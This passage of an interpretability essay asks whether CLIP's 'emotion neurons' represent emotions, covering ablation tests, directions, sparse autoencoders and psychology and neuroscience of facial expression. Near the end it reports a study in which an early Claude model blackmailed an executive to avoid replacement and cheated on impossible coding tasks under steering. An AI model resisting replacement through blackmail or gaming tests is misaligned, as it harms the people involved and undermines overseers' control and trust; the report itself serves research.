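But a null result fits other explanations too. The neurons might only correlate with the emotion, or the selection might have missed the ones that matter. Whether there are neurons for fear is therefore a separate question from whether a particular set of neurons was the right one. The 34.7% for Gemma is an average over five emotions, so it could hide a null result for one of them.

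*Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) reports a related problem in an earlier study, where interventions at different layers had unstable effects. The paper suggests that emotion may therefore depend on processing spread across layers rather than on isolated parts.

### What carries over to CLIP

These studies make it more plausible that a trained network can contain units that matter more for one emotion than for others. They also provide a good design for testing the claim, with separate pictures for selecting and testing units, random controls, and a comparison between emotions.

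The size of the effects doesn't carry over to CLIP. The studies of speech and faces switched off hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. In RN50x4, 0.5% of the last layer would be about 13 neurons, while a claim about CLIP's happiness neuron concerns only one. The models in those studies were also instruction-tuned (further trained to follow requests), and most of the tests asked them to name an emotion. CLIP had no such training and only compares a picture with captions.

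Switching off a decoder neuron also can't show whether one unit in the image encoder or hundreds represented the emotion, because the decoder neuron receives information that has already passed through that encoder.

CLIP's image encoder never receives the captions, so a neuron there can't represent the chosen answer, which makes CLIP easier to interpret in this respect. The neuron could still represent something close to a caption word, such as "shocked", since training rewarded that.

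### An ablation experiment for CLIP

A matching experiment would use text-free photographs of people showing different emotions, plus a copy of each with the face edited to look neutral. CLIP would choose among captions such as "a photo of a happy person" and "a photo of a sad person", in several wordings. The researchers would then set the happiness neuron to zero at all 81 grid positions, recompute the attention pooling, and measure how CLIP's choices change for every emotion. They should also try replacing the activation with its average over ordinary photographs, in case zero is an unusual value for the neuron.

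Accuracy alone may be too coarse to show the effect of removing a single neuron. Suppose a smiling face scores 27 for "happy" and 25 for "sad" (cosine times 100), and the happiness neuron contributes 1.5 to the first score and 0.3 to the second. Removing the neuron would lower the scores to 25.5 and 24.7, ignoring the small change in the embedding's length. The answer would still be "happy", but the gap between the scores would fall from 2.0 to 0.8. The experiment should therefore record the gap as well as the answer.

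Researchers could use much better controls than five random sets. Only attention pooling follows this layer, so they could store the layer's activations once and then switch off each of the 2,560 neurons in turn with little computation. This would show how the happiness neuron's effect ranks among the others. If switching it off reduced the lead of "happy" on smiling faces more than switching off almost any other neuron, and barely affected sad faces or object recognition, the label would have causal support. If a hundred neurons had similar effects, happiness would look like a property of the group.

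To deal with redundancy, researchers could use one set of photographs to rank the neurons by how much each contributes to "happy", then switch off the top 2, 5, 10 and so on while testing on other photographs. They could also take the neutral faces and raise the happiness neuron to its typical level for a smile. This should shift CLIP's output towards "happy" more than towards other pleasant words, such as "proud" or "relaxed".

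The same ablation should be run separately on images of smiling faces, cheerful scenes without faces, and the written word "joy". The happiness neuron responds to both smiles and the word, but CLIP might depend on it for only one of them. If switching it off affected only the images of the word, the neuron would have a causal role in reading about happiness but little in judging faces.

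## Single neurons, directions and sparse features

Even if switching off the happiness neuron changed nothing, CLIP might still represent happiness clearly in a pattern spread over many neurons, which a search for a single neuron would miss.

### A direction that no neuron matches

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, $p$ and $q$. Both respond to faces, and more strongly to larger ones, but $p$ favours crying faces and $q$ favours laughing ones:

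| Picture | $p$ | $q$ | $p-q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| crying, close-up | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| crying, across a room | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| crying, far away | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| laughing, close-up | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| laughing, across a room | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| laughing, far away | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Neither neuron separates the two expressions. For example, $p$ has an activation of 3 both for someone crying across a room and for a laughing close-up. But the difference $p-q$ separates them perfectly. It is a direction, a list of weights $w_k$ that gives each picture the score

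$$s=\sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$. The weights here are 1 and −1. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The usual tests would not detect this. The top examples for $p$ would include both crying and laughing faces, so people would probably label $p$ "faces". Switching $p$ off would lower the laughing close-up's score from −2 to −5 and the crying close-up's score from 2 to −3. So $p$ would seem to matter for every emotion, even though the layer as a whole distinguishes crying from laughing without error.

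A layer can also hold more features than it has neurons. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but they can fit three directions at 120 degrees to one another, perhaps for sad, happy and angry. Because these three directions aren't at right angles, each feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others, which does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a common explanation for polysemantic neurons.

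### The case for neurons, and a city without one

Goh and colleagues started with neurons because, in their experience, single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions. They note that earlier work had found the same. They give no numbers for this impression, but it is plausible because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons different from other directions.

Comparing a neuron with a random direction is a weak test, though. Across 2,560 neurons, a random direction of length one has a typical weight of about 0.02 per neuron, so it responds to a little of everything. A stronger test is to compare a happiness neuron with a direction chosen because it tracks happiness.

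The same researchers also gave San Francisco as a counterexample. CLIP often recognised the city, although they found no neuron for it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* suggests that the network encodes the city "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold". A manifold here is something like a curved surface among the possible activations, on which similar neighbourhoods might lie close together. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates that CLIP could recognise an emotion even if researchers found no neuron for it.

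The emotion equations already go beyond single neurons. "Jealous = success + grumpy" is a direction with most of its weights at zero.

But combining neurons doesn't guarantee a clean label. When Goh and colleagues combined the neurons that respond to Russia on a map, the combination also responded strongly to Pepe the frog, a cartoon used as a white nationalist symbol in the United States. They doubted that Russians would see Pepe as a symbol of Russia.

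### Looking for emotion directions in CLIP

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of emotion directions in CLIP. They argue that researchers should study patterns across many neurons directly, rather than through individual neurons. They compare this to human psychology, which one could in principle derive from neurotransmitters, though that isn't necessarily a useful way to study it.

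They used a CLIP model with a vision transformer and pictures of a single cartoon character, Mery, from a collection called FERG-DB. For each of six emotions, they used 512 pictures to find a direction between that emotion and a neutral expression. They then tested on 128 pictures whether the direction could detect the emotion:

| Emotion | Accuracy at the best of 12 layers |
|---|---|
| happiness | 74.2% |
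| fear | 73.4% |
| anger | 72.7% |
| surprise | 68.8% |
| sadness | 61.7% |
| disgust | 60.9% |

The paper doesn't give a chance level. Each test has two possible answers, emotion or neutral, so guessing would get 50% if the test pictures were evenly split.

Reporting the best of 12 layers makes the results look better than they are. If all 12 directions were useless and their errors independent, the best would still score about 57% on average, and it would reach disgust's 60.9% about one time in ten. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so picking the best layer probably inflates the scores by less than this. The happiness score is far above what chance would produce, but the evidence for disgust and sadness is weak.

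In another experiment, Zou and colleagues tested language models for truthful answers. Scores were between 0.2 and 10 points lower when they chose the layer using separate validation data than when they reported the best layer's score.

The modest scores could be due to the method, so they don't show that CLIP represents emotion poorly. The method finds the main direction of variation in the activations, which might follow the turn of Mery's head instead of her expression. A classifier trained on the emotion labels might do better. Conversely, the 74% on one character could come from the shape of her mouth, and the direction might fail on photographs. The experiment also has no comparison with single neurons, one of which might have scored 74% too, so it can't show that a direction is the better unit.

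### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

To find a direction for happiness, researchers have to decide in advance to look for happiness. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that takes the numbers $v$ from one layer, turns them into a longer list $\phi(v)$ in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds $v$ from that list. In the simplest version,

$$\phi(v)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\mathsf T}(v-b)\big)\qquad\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\mathsf T}\,\phi(v)+b$$

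and training minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\phi(v)\rVert_1$$

The loss increases with the error in the copy $\hat v$ and with the total activation of the features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of $\phi(v)$ is one sparse feature, which is usually inactive and corresponds to a direction in the original layer, given by its row in $W_{\text{dec}}$.

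Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three arrows for sad, happy and angry, $b$ is zero, and a picture is sad with a strength of 2. The cosine between any two arrows is −0.5, so the encoder computes 2 for sad and −1 for each of the others. The ReLU turns this into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the input exactly. If the picture is sad and angry, each with a strength of 2, the features come out as 1, 0 and 1, and the copy is half as long as the input. The method therefore recovers overlapping features best when few are active at once.

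### How far the features respond to one thing

Pach and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model, using photographs from ImageNet. They used newer autoencoders that directly limit the number of active features, usually to about 20 per picture. They then gave every unit a monosemanticity score, which is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, weighted towards pairs in which both pictures activate the unit strongly. They measured similarity with a separate vision network, DINOv2. A score near 1 means the unit responds only to pictures that are nearly alike.

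In each layer tested, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best sparse feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer, the type of autoencoder and the number of features. Having more features than units doesn't fully explain the difference, because even when an autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original units.

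The gap exaggerates how much worse the original units are. Most of them are active to some degree for every picture, so ordinary pictures dominate their averages. Suppose a collection has 50,000 pictures, a typical one activates the unit at half strength, and the top 100 all show crying faces. The pairs among those 100 would make up less than 0.002% of the total weight, so the score would stay close to zero despite the consistent top examples.

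These units also differ from the emotion neurons in RN50x4 because they are entries in a vision transformer's class token or final embedding, and no ReLU sets their weaker values to zero. The 0.01 therefore isn't an estimate for the happiness neuron.

People broadly agreed with the score. In 1,000 questions, Pach and colleagues showed raters the top 16 pictures for each of two units and asked which set was more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two units' scores were very far apart.

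For emotion, though, a high score could be the wrong goal. The score favors narrow features, but the emotion neurons were interesting because they responded to several kinds of cue. DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions, so its representations of a smiling face and an image of the word "joy" would presumably be quite different. A feature that responded to both would therefore get a low score, while a feature for close-ups of one kind of grin would get a high one.

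The features also reproduced only part of the variation in the original numbers, 66.8% with about 20 active at a time and 74.9% with 50. The missing part could include small differences in expression, especially since the autoencoders learned from photographs sorted by object. But *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for studying vision models, reports that replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy sometimes lowered the model's loss, so some of the missing part may be noise. It also reports that good autoencoders for vision can need many more active features than those for language.

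Pach and colleagues also tested whether the features affect a model's output. They attached an autoencoder to the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, gave the model a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they raised a feature for pencils, the poem turned to pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. In a larger test, they raised 1,000 features one at a time and asked for a one-word description of the blank picture. The average similarity between the answer and the feature's top pictures was 0.259, compared with 0.212 without the change. Randomly paired pictures and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. The published examples are mostly objects, such as knives, laptops and shipwrecks, so a feature for crying would be a natural one to test next.

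Other groups have found sparse autoencoders useful on similar models. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, applied them to CLIP, SigLIP and two other models. The autoencoders reproduced the embeddings better than other ways of learning directions did, and used fewer active features. Zaigrajew (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, extracted more than 120 nameable concepts from CLIP. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports exploratory experiments on multimodal language models, which found some evidence of features shared between pictures and language. A general happiness feature would have to be shared in this way.

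### Pallbearers and fighting animals

One researcher has applied sparse features to emotion directly, in an undated web post called *Decoding Emotion in Vision-Language Models*. It uses an autoencoder with 262,144 features, trained on 210 million images from Reddit, of which 128 are active for any picture. The researcher ran it on EMOTIC, a set of about 23,000 photographs of people labelled with 26 emotions, and averaged the features over all the pictures with a given label. The five highest-ranking features for two of the labels were:

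| "Sadness" | "Peace" |
|---|---|
| American pallbearers carrying veterans' caskets | people tanning their legs at the beach |
| Ghana's dancing pallbearers, an internet meme | people passed out on couches |
| obituary photographs | black-and-white photographs of older people on benches |
| African safari animals fighting | priests giving sermons |
| pallbearers from other countries | bikes |

The post's image encoder is almost certainly SigLIP and not OpenAI's CLIP, although the post doesn't name it. A companion post, *Interpretable Emotional Intelligence*, names SigLIP and credits the embeddings to a developer called osmarks, who published a converted SigLIP model for an image search engine (*SigLIP-So400m/14@384*). The autoencoder takes 1,152 numbers per picture, which fits that model but none of the CLIP models OpenAI released. Like CLIP, SigLIP learned from pictures and captions, so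 the result is relevant to CLIP, but it isn't evidence about CLIP's own neurons.

Most of the "sadness" features represent occasions for sadness, and none represents a sad face. Three of the five are for pallbearers, which shows how finely a very wide autoencoder can divide a subject. It may therefore have no single feature for sadness, only a large set of features associated with sad pictures.

The fighting animals feature is harder to explain, because EMOTIC consists of photographs of people. The researcher named the features after the Reddit images that fit them best, but the ranking is based on how strongly they respond to EMOTIC pictures. Perhaps this feature responds weakly to something in those pictures that has little to do with lions, such as dry grass or bodies close together. Its label, like that of the mental illness neuron, could fit only its strongest activations.

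The post calls its approach unsupervised. The autoencoder was trained without labels, but the EMOTIC labels determined which features counted as "sadness". A feature common in photographs of people could also rank highly for many emotions. The companion post reduced this problem by subtracting the features of other emotions. It used a different autoencoder, with about 65,000 features, and found that the top three features for "disapproval" all showed women, while one for "esteem" showed groups of men from television series. The researcher suspects that this bias could come from SigLIP, EMOTIC or Reddit.

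All of this is informal work by one person, who chose the labels by looking at the images that activated each feature most. It is a useful example of what sparse features for emotion can look like, but others would have to repeat it before anyone relied on the rankings.

### What a whole embedding can do

Any one unit of an embedding carries only part of the embedding's information. Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026) give a rough idea of how well a classifier can do with far more of that information in *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, which uses the same photographs. They gave the whole photograph to a CLIP model and a crop of the person to a smaller network, then trained a classifier on both outputs.

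They measured average precision, which is high if the people with a given label rank near the top of the classifier's list. The mean over the 26 emotions was 34.52%, but the results varied widely:

| Emotion | Average precision |
|---|---|
| engagement | 88.52% |
| happiness | 80.34% |
| surprise | 10.28% |
| fear | 10.44% |
| embarrassment | 3.66% |

A random ranking gets a score about equal to the share of people who have the label, so some of this variation reflects how common each emotion is in EMOTIC. Happiness is a common label and embarrassment is a rare one, and the scores alone don't show how far each is above chance.

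These results also can't be attributed to CLIP alone. Abbas and colleagues retrained its last four blocks on EMOTIC and didn't report a version without the network that processes the person's body. An older system that also combined the person with the scene scored about 27% to 28%, but it differed in too many other ways to show how much CLIP added. Abbas and colleagues also tried several methods for reducing bias or helping with rare emotions, but none improved the score.

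The low score for surprise still suggests that a neuron with clear top examples, such as the "shocked" neuron in RN50x4, may be of little help with a small, half-hidden face in an ordinary photograph. The score comes from a different CLIP model, so it is only a reason to test the neuron on such pictures.

### Choosing between the units

| Unit | How researchers find it | Supervision | How its label can go wrong |
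|---|---|---|---|
| neuron | take a unit the network already has and look at what activates it | none to find it; people or another model to name it | it may respond to several subjects, or fit its label only when strongly active |
| direction | compare activations for, say, happy and neutral pictures | usually pictures sorted by emotion | it may follow something else that differs between the groups, such as one character's mouth |
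| sparse feature | train an autoencoder on a layer, then inspect or rank its features | none for training; usually labels to pick out features for an emotion | it may describe an occasion such as a funeral, or cover only a fragment of the emotion |

Work on emotion in language models already relies mostly on directions. In CLIP, neurons have one practical advantage over directions and sparse features, because everyone who studies RN50x4 gets the same 2,560 neurons. Directions change with the pictures used to find them, and sparse features also change with the size and settings of the autoencoder. This makes neurons convenient to study, but it isn't evidence that they are the units in which CLIP represents emotion.

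A direct comparison of single neurons, directions and sparse features would use the same layer and the same photographs for each. Researchers could choose the neuron, direction and sparse feature that best follow sadness in one set of pictures, then measure how well each correlates with people's judgements of a second set. The second set matters most for the direction, because its 2,560 adjustable weights can fit a few hundred pictures perfectly by chance.

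"Sadness neuron" would be a reasonable description if the best neuron did nearly as well as the direction. If the direction did much better and spread its weight over hundreds of neurons, CLIP would still represent sadness, but not in a single neuron. The sparse feature could do worse than both if the autoencoder had split sadness into separate features for funerals, obituaries and tears. Adding several features together would then be a fairer test than using the best one alone.

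## What an abstract affective feature would be

Goh and colleagues call most emotion neurons "very abstract", which could mean several things. In most photographs the cues match the emotion, so a neuron that only adds up cues will seem to respond to the emotion itself. Testing the neurons on pictures with misleading cues can show which meaning applies.

### Three grades of abstraction

A cue detector responds to one visible thing, such as upturned lips. The silly expression neuron may be a cue detector if it detects only duckface.

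A cue summary adds up responses to many things associated with an emotion word. For "happy", these might be smiles, balloons, confetti and the word "joy" written in the image.

A concept representation responds to the emotion a well-informed observer would infer from the whole situation, even when the most obvious cues suggest a different one. The standard is the observer's judgement because a photograph can't establish what the person felt.

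The difference between the last two can be put in symbols. If $c_k$ is the strength of cue $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, a cue summary computes

$$s=\sum_k w_k\,c_k$$

and a cue detector is the case with only one cue. In such a sum, a cue has the same effect wherever it appears. In a concept representation its effect depends on the rest of the picture. Tears make a funeral guest look less happy, but they needn't make a bride look less happy. One can measure this with four pictures, two of weddings and two of funerals:

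$$D=\big[s(\text{wedding, tears})-s(\text{wedding})\big]-\big[s(\text{funeral, tears})-s(\text{funeral})\big]$$

Suppose a wedding gives a happiness neuron a value of 3, a funeral gives it −3, and tears subtract 2 at either event. Then $D$ is 0, as it is for any plain sum. If tears subtract 2 at the funeral and nothing at the wedding, $D$ is 2. Researchers would have to measure the neuron before the ReLU, because the ReLU would set both funeral values to 0, and $D$ would then be −2 even for the plain sum.

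A positive $D$ is necessary for a concept representation but doesn't establish one. Images of crying brides are common and often have captions about happy tears, so the network could have learned "crying in a white dress" as another cue for happiness. Less familiar situations would be more informative, such as a man crying as he hugs a muddy dog beside a torn "missing" poster.

### Four hard cases

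For a neuron labelled "happy", the three grades make different predictions:

| Picture | Cue detector (smiles) | Cue summary | Concept representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| bride in tears at her wedding | weak | middling: flowers and dress raise it, tears lower it | strong |
| polite smile at a funeral | strong | middling: the smile raises it, the coffin lowers it | weak |
| "SO HAPPY" on a sign taped to a broken-down car | none | strong, because of the words | weak |
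| empty room after a party | none | strong, because of balloons and streamers | depends on what happened there |

The empty room contains nobody who could be happy, so a neuron for the emotion of a person in the picture should not respond to it, but a neuron for happy content should. Two photographs of a party could show the same balloons, one with a cake that the guests have eaten and the other with a whole cake and twelve clean plates. A cue summary would give nearly the same value to both, although most people would find the second picture sad because it suggests that no guests came.

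Nobody seems to have published a test of CLIP's emotion neurons on any of these cases, but there is some related evidence. The surprise neuron stays active when most of the face is hidden, which is evidence against it detecting a single facial cue, unless that cue is in the visible part. The creative neuron responds to art studios, which resembles the empty room case and is what we would expect from a neuron that summarises cues. The closest evidence on the sarcastic sign is CLIP's strong tendency to go by a written colour word rather than the colour of the ink. If emotion words work the same way, CLIP would respond to the sign's literal meaning.

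Tests show that people and some other models combine a face with its surroundings. *VIBE* (2025), a paper on how well vision-language models read social situations, cites work by Aviezer and colleagues in which people interpreted the same facial expression differently when the body posture changed. It also distinguishes between a model failing to detect an emotional cue and detecting it but drawing the wrong conclusion. The same distinction applies to the hard cases. If a happiness neuron responds weakly to the bride, researchers should check whether the layer carries any information about the wedding.

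*Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on judging emotion from a face in its context. Accounting for the salience of the facial expression raised the correlation between the model's estimates and the target ratings from 0.584 to 0.680 for valence and from 0.600 to 0.661 for the basic emotions. So a model given both the face and the context can still weigh them poorly without this adjustment.

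Work that uses CLIP to recognize emotion in context can't show whether a CLIP unit weighs a facial expression against its context. The system of Abbas and colleagues combines CLIP's output with a second network's, and the final classifier could be the part that learns when to give a smile less weight.

### Topics rather than concepts

Goh and colleagues interpret their neurons as visual versions of topics, which is close to a cue summary. They compare the neurons to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words from similar contexts. A topic feature for weddings would be high for "bride", "cake" and "vows", which are different things that appear together. CLIP's neurons similarly respond to pictures of associated things. A neuron for Barack Obama responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responds to breakfast.

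Rendered words show it too. For an image of a word, the team took the neurons' activations, subtracted the average over many words, and looked for the words with the most similar result. The nearest words to "France" included "French", "Francis", "Paris", "Les" and "Des". An older embedding, trained on text, gave Austria, Belgium and Germany. Those are words that could replace "France" in a sentence, whereas CLIP's list mostly has things that appear alongside France, plus a name with similar spelling. (The contrast isn't perfect. For "Xbox", CLIP's list also includes a rival, Nintendo.)

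A happiness neuron of this kind would respond to birthday cakes because they accompany happiness. That supports the team's caution about the term "concept neuron", which suggests the highest of the three grades. The older term "grandmother neuron", for a hypothetical brain cell that responds very specifically to one's grandmother, fits no better, because CLIP's neurons also respond to associated things.

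### How much a face reveals

A neuron could detect every smile perfectly and still be a poor guide to happiness. Barrett and colleagues explain why in terms of reverse inference, which means reasoning from a facial movement back to the emotion behind it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a smiling person is happy is

$$P(\text{happy}\mid\text{smile})=\frac{P(\text{smile}\mid\text{happy})\,P(\text{happy})}{P(\text{smile}\mid\text{happy})\,P(\text{happy})+P(\text{smile}\mid\text{not happy})\,P(\text{not happy})}$$

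They set four conditions for such an inference. People must make the movement often when they have the emotion (reliability) and rarely otherwise (specificity). Both must hold across situations and cultures (generalizability), and there must be good reason to think the person is in that state (validity).

They cite a meta-analysis of reliability that covered 47 studies and 3,599 participants. The average correlation between an emotion and its expected facial configuration was 0.32. In studies that counted occurrences, people showed the expected configuration in 19% of emotional episodes on average. Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make the same face without feeling the emotion.

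The missing number, how often people smile when they aren't happy, greatly affects how well a smile indicates happiness. If people are happy 20% of the time, smile in 19% of those moments and smile in 2% of their other moments, a smiling person has a 70% chance of being happy. If they smile in 10% of their other moments instead, the chance falls to 32%.

Two field studies of judo fighters suggest that a smile can depend on more than happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other showed a Duchenne smile, which also raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people take as a sign of real happiness. Whether fighters were interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they reported being.

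Culture also affects how people interpret facial expressions. In the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, people see the wide-eyed gasping face, the standard picture of fear, as a threat.

Validity is the hardest condition to meet, because researchers have no direct measure of the emotion to compare the face with. They rely on participants' reports, observers' judgements, or what a situation is expected to make people feel. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer the term "agreement" to "accuracy". A test of a concept representation in CLIP has the same limit, because its results can only be compared with people's judgements.

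Barrett and colleagues also found that people produce the expected facial expressions more reliably when they pose than when they react spontaneously. Many photographs on the web are posed, so faces probably match emotions more closely in CLIP's training data than in everyday life. A neuron that detects these stereotyped expressions may therefore be very good for matching captions but much worse for judging how someone feels when they aren't posing.

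Defenders of expression-based inference dispute how weak the evidence is. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) followed their earlier meta-analysis with another, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, and concluded that there was no meaningful association between emotions and the predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from their numbers. It points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and would be larger if the analysis hadn't left out some studies, such as those on "amusement".

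Both sides can be right about the numbers. A correlation of 0.32 is fairly large for a psychological effect and shows that faces and emotions are connected. But it accounts for only about 10% of the variance, which is too little to tell what a person feels from a single look at their face.

*Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue as the review by Barrett and colleagues, gives a different reply. It argues that the six standard faces fail because they are too crude, and that testing six emotions with one face each does not test facial expression in general. People distinguish dozens of emotions and express them with combinations of face, body and voice, such as the smile of embarrassment or a triumphant posture.

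*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides some support. The average facial response to a video predicted the average reported experience well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, but predictions from one person's response were only modestly accurate. Participants were also told to use their faces expressively, which probably strengthened the link. CLIP gets one picture at a time and can't average over a group who watched the same video.

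Richer combinations of cues would help a feature that summarises cues as well as one that represents a concept. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) describes a paper by Cowen and colleagues that used machine learning to study how expressions vary with social context in real-world behaviour. If that title is right, face and setting usually go together, so adding up the two will usually give the right answer. Ordinary photographs are then a poor test of which grade a neuron belongs to.

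### What neurons in the human brain follow

Quiroga placed cells like the Halle Berry neuron, now often called concept cells, at the end of a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual memory-related information". Goh and colleagues left out the reference to memory when they quoted him, because it was less relevant to their subject. But Quiroga was describing how people connect what they see with what they remember, and CLIP has no memory of past events.

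The comparison also works better for people than for emotions. A clear photograph of Halle Berry is enough to identify her, but someone smiling in a clear photograph may not be happy. A cell that responds to all the usual cues for a person can therefore be right nearly every time, while a cell that does the same for an emotion will be wrong whenever the cues are misleading.

Recordings from the amygdala, a deep brain structure that helps people recognise emotion in faces, are more directly relevant to the question. *Neurons in the human amygdala selective for perceived emotion* (Wang, Tudusciuc and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings from 210 neurons in seven neurosurgical patients with implanted electrodes. The patients looked at degraded pictures of fearful and happy faces and pressed a button to say which emotion they saw. When they answered correctly, some neurons responded differently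 to fearful and happy faces. When a patient answered incorrectly, the activity of these neurons matched the emotion the patient reported, not the one shown. Neurons in the neighbouring hippocampus carried information about the emotion shown but not about the patient's judgement.

This separates the displayed emotion from the perceived one, which top examples alone can't do. But it doesn't show that the amygdala neurons represent concepts in the sense used here. They followed the viewer's judgement even when it was mistaken, the pictures showed no situation from which to judge the emotion, and the responses depended mostly on judgements about the eye region.

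A later study, *The human amygdala parametrically encodes the intensity of specific facial emotions*, recorded 234 neurons in nine patients. Of these, 96 responded to faces, and 33 varied with how fearful or happy the face was. According to Neuroscience News' *Facial Expressions*, patients sometimes judged the same ambiguous face fearful at one time and happy at another, and the emotion neurons' activity indicated which judgment they made. This is stronger evidence than errors on different pictures, because the picture stayed the same.

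The brain also has simpler units. *Encoding of facial features by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus that encode features such as the eyes or the mouth, something like cue detectors. In *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus* (Cao, Todorov and colleagues, 2022), people were given two different instructions for the same faces. Neural responses to how trustworthy or dominant a face looked changed with the instructions, while responses to low-level facial features did not.

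### The same test in CLIP

An equivalent experiment for CLIP would use degraded or blended pictures of fearful and happy faces and two captions, "a photo of a fearful person" and "a photo of a happy person". Researchers would collect the pictures that CLIP matches with the wrong caption and check whether the happiness neuron's activation corresponds to the emotion in the picture or to the caption CLIP chose.

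The neuron itself affects which label CLIP chooses. Suppose a fearful face scores 25.1 for "happy" and 24.9 for "fearful" (cosine times 100), and the neuron contributes 0.5 to the first score and 0.1 to the second. Without the neuron's contribution, the scores would be 24.6 and 24.8, and CLIP would correctly choose "fearful". Counting this picture as a case where the neuron's activation matches CLIP's error would be circular, because the neuron caused the error. The researchers should therefore compute CLIP's choice with the neuron fixed at its average value, and sort the pictures by that choice.

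A more serious problem is that a cue detector could pass this test. If blurring makes a frightened mouth look like a grin, the apparent grin both activates a smile detector and shifts the rest of CLIP towards "happy". The patients avoided this problem by giving different answers to the same picture. CLIP can't be tested this way, because the same picture always produces the same activations and the image encoder receives neither the captions nor any instructions.

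The better equivalent keeps the face fixed and changes its surroundings. Researchers could place one tearful face in a wedding, a funeral and a plain room, ask people which emotion they see, and compute $D$ for the happiness neuron. If the neuron's value tracked people's judgements beyond what the scenes produce without the face, it would follow perceived emotion in a way that a cue detector or a plain sum can't. A neuron that failed might still contribute to a direction that passed, so the test should cover both neurons and directions.

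### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a test of this general kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured the activity of their emotion vectors on prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user says they took a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The emotional wording stayed the same, so a summary of emotion words couldn't produce this result. The "afraid" vector might still track danger rather than fear, but even that requires combining the number with the drug it refers to.

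The vectors also affect what the model does. When choosing between two tasks, Claude tended to prefer the one that activated vectors for pleasant emotions, and raising such a vector while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option. In another test, an early, unreleased version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 22% of these scenarios. Raising the "desperate" vector increased the rate, and raising the "calm" vector reduced it.

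A moderate increase in "anger" led to more blackmail, but after a large increase the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, raising "desperate" led to more cheating, sometimes in text that read as calm and methodical, so a reader looking for emotional language would have missed it.

CLIP's happiness neuron has no comparable role. It only changes the embedding of a picture, which changes how well the picture matches each caption. CLIP has no tasks to prefer and takes no actions. If a robot used CLIP's scores to decide whom to approach, the neuron could affect the robot's behaviour, but only through the rule somebody had written for using those scores. The Claude result makes it more plausible that training on human language can produce fairly abstract emotion representations, but it does not show that CLIP has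 them.

Neither result shows that a model has feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues write that their findings don't show whether language models feel anything, and they use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion. Their steering experiments concern what the model does, so someone could accept all the results and still think that it feels nothing. In CLIP, the evidence is only that a neuron responds to pictures and words about an emotion, so an active crying neuron is no sign that CLIP is sad.

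### From faces and words to the emotion

The argument that the happiness neuron represents happiness needs four premises:

1. The neuron responds to smiling faces and to the rendered word "joy".
2. Smiles and the letters of "joy" look nothing alike, so CLIP must have learned to connect them through captions.
3. What connects them is the concept of happiness, and not the topics and occasions that people mention in the same captions.
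4. CLIP uses the neuron's activity as information about happiness.

Examples of the neuron responding to smiles and "joy" are well documented, but nobody has counted how many smiles it misses. Captions almost certainly play a role, whether the neuron detects a shared feature or computes an OR. The neuron's activity feeds directly into the embedding, but testing how CLIP uses it still requires an ablation experiment.

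The weakest premise is that the neuron represents the concept of happiness. A neuron for a related topic, such as celebration, would respond to the same smiles and the same word, so every response reported in 2021 fits both interpretations. More examples of happy faces and happy words wouldn't distinguish them, because the two kinds of neuron would respond differently only when the cues are misleading. If the neuron responded as strongly to a room with an untouched cake as to one where the guests had eaten the cake, "celebration" would be a better label than "happy".
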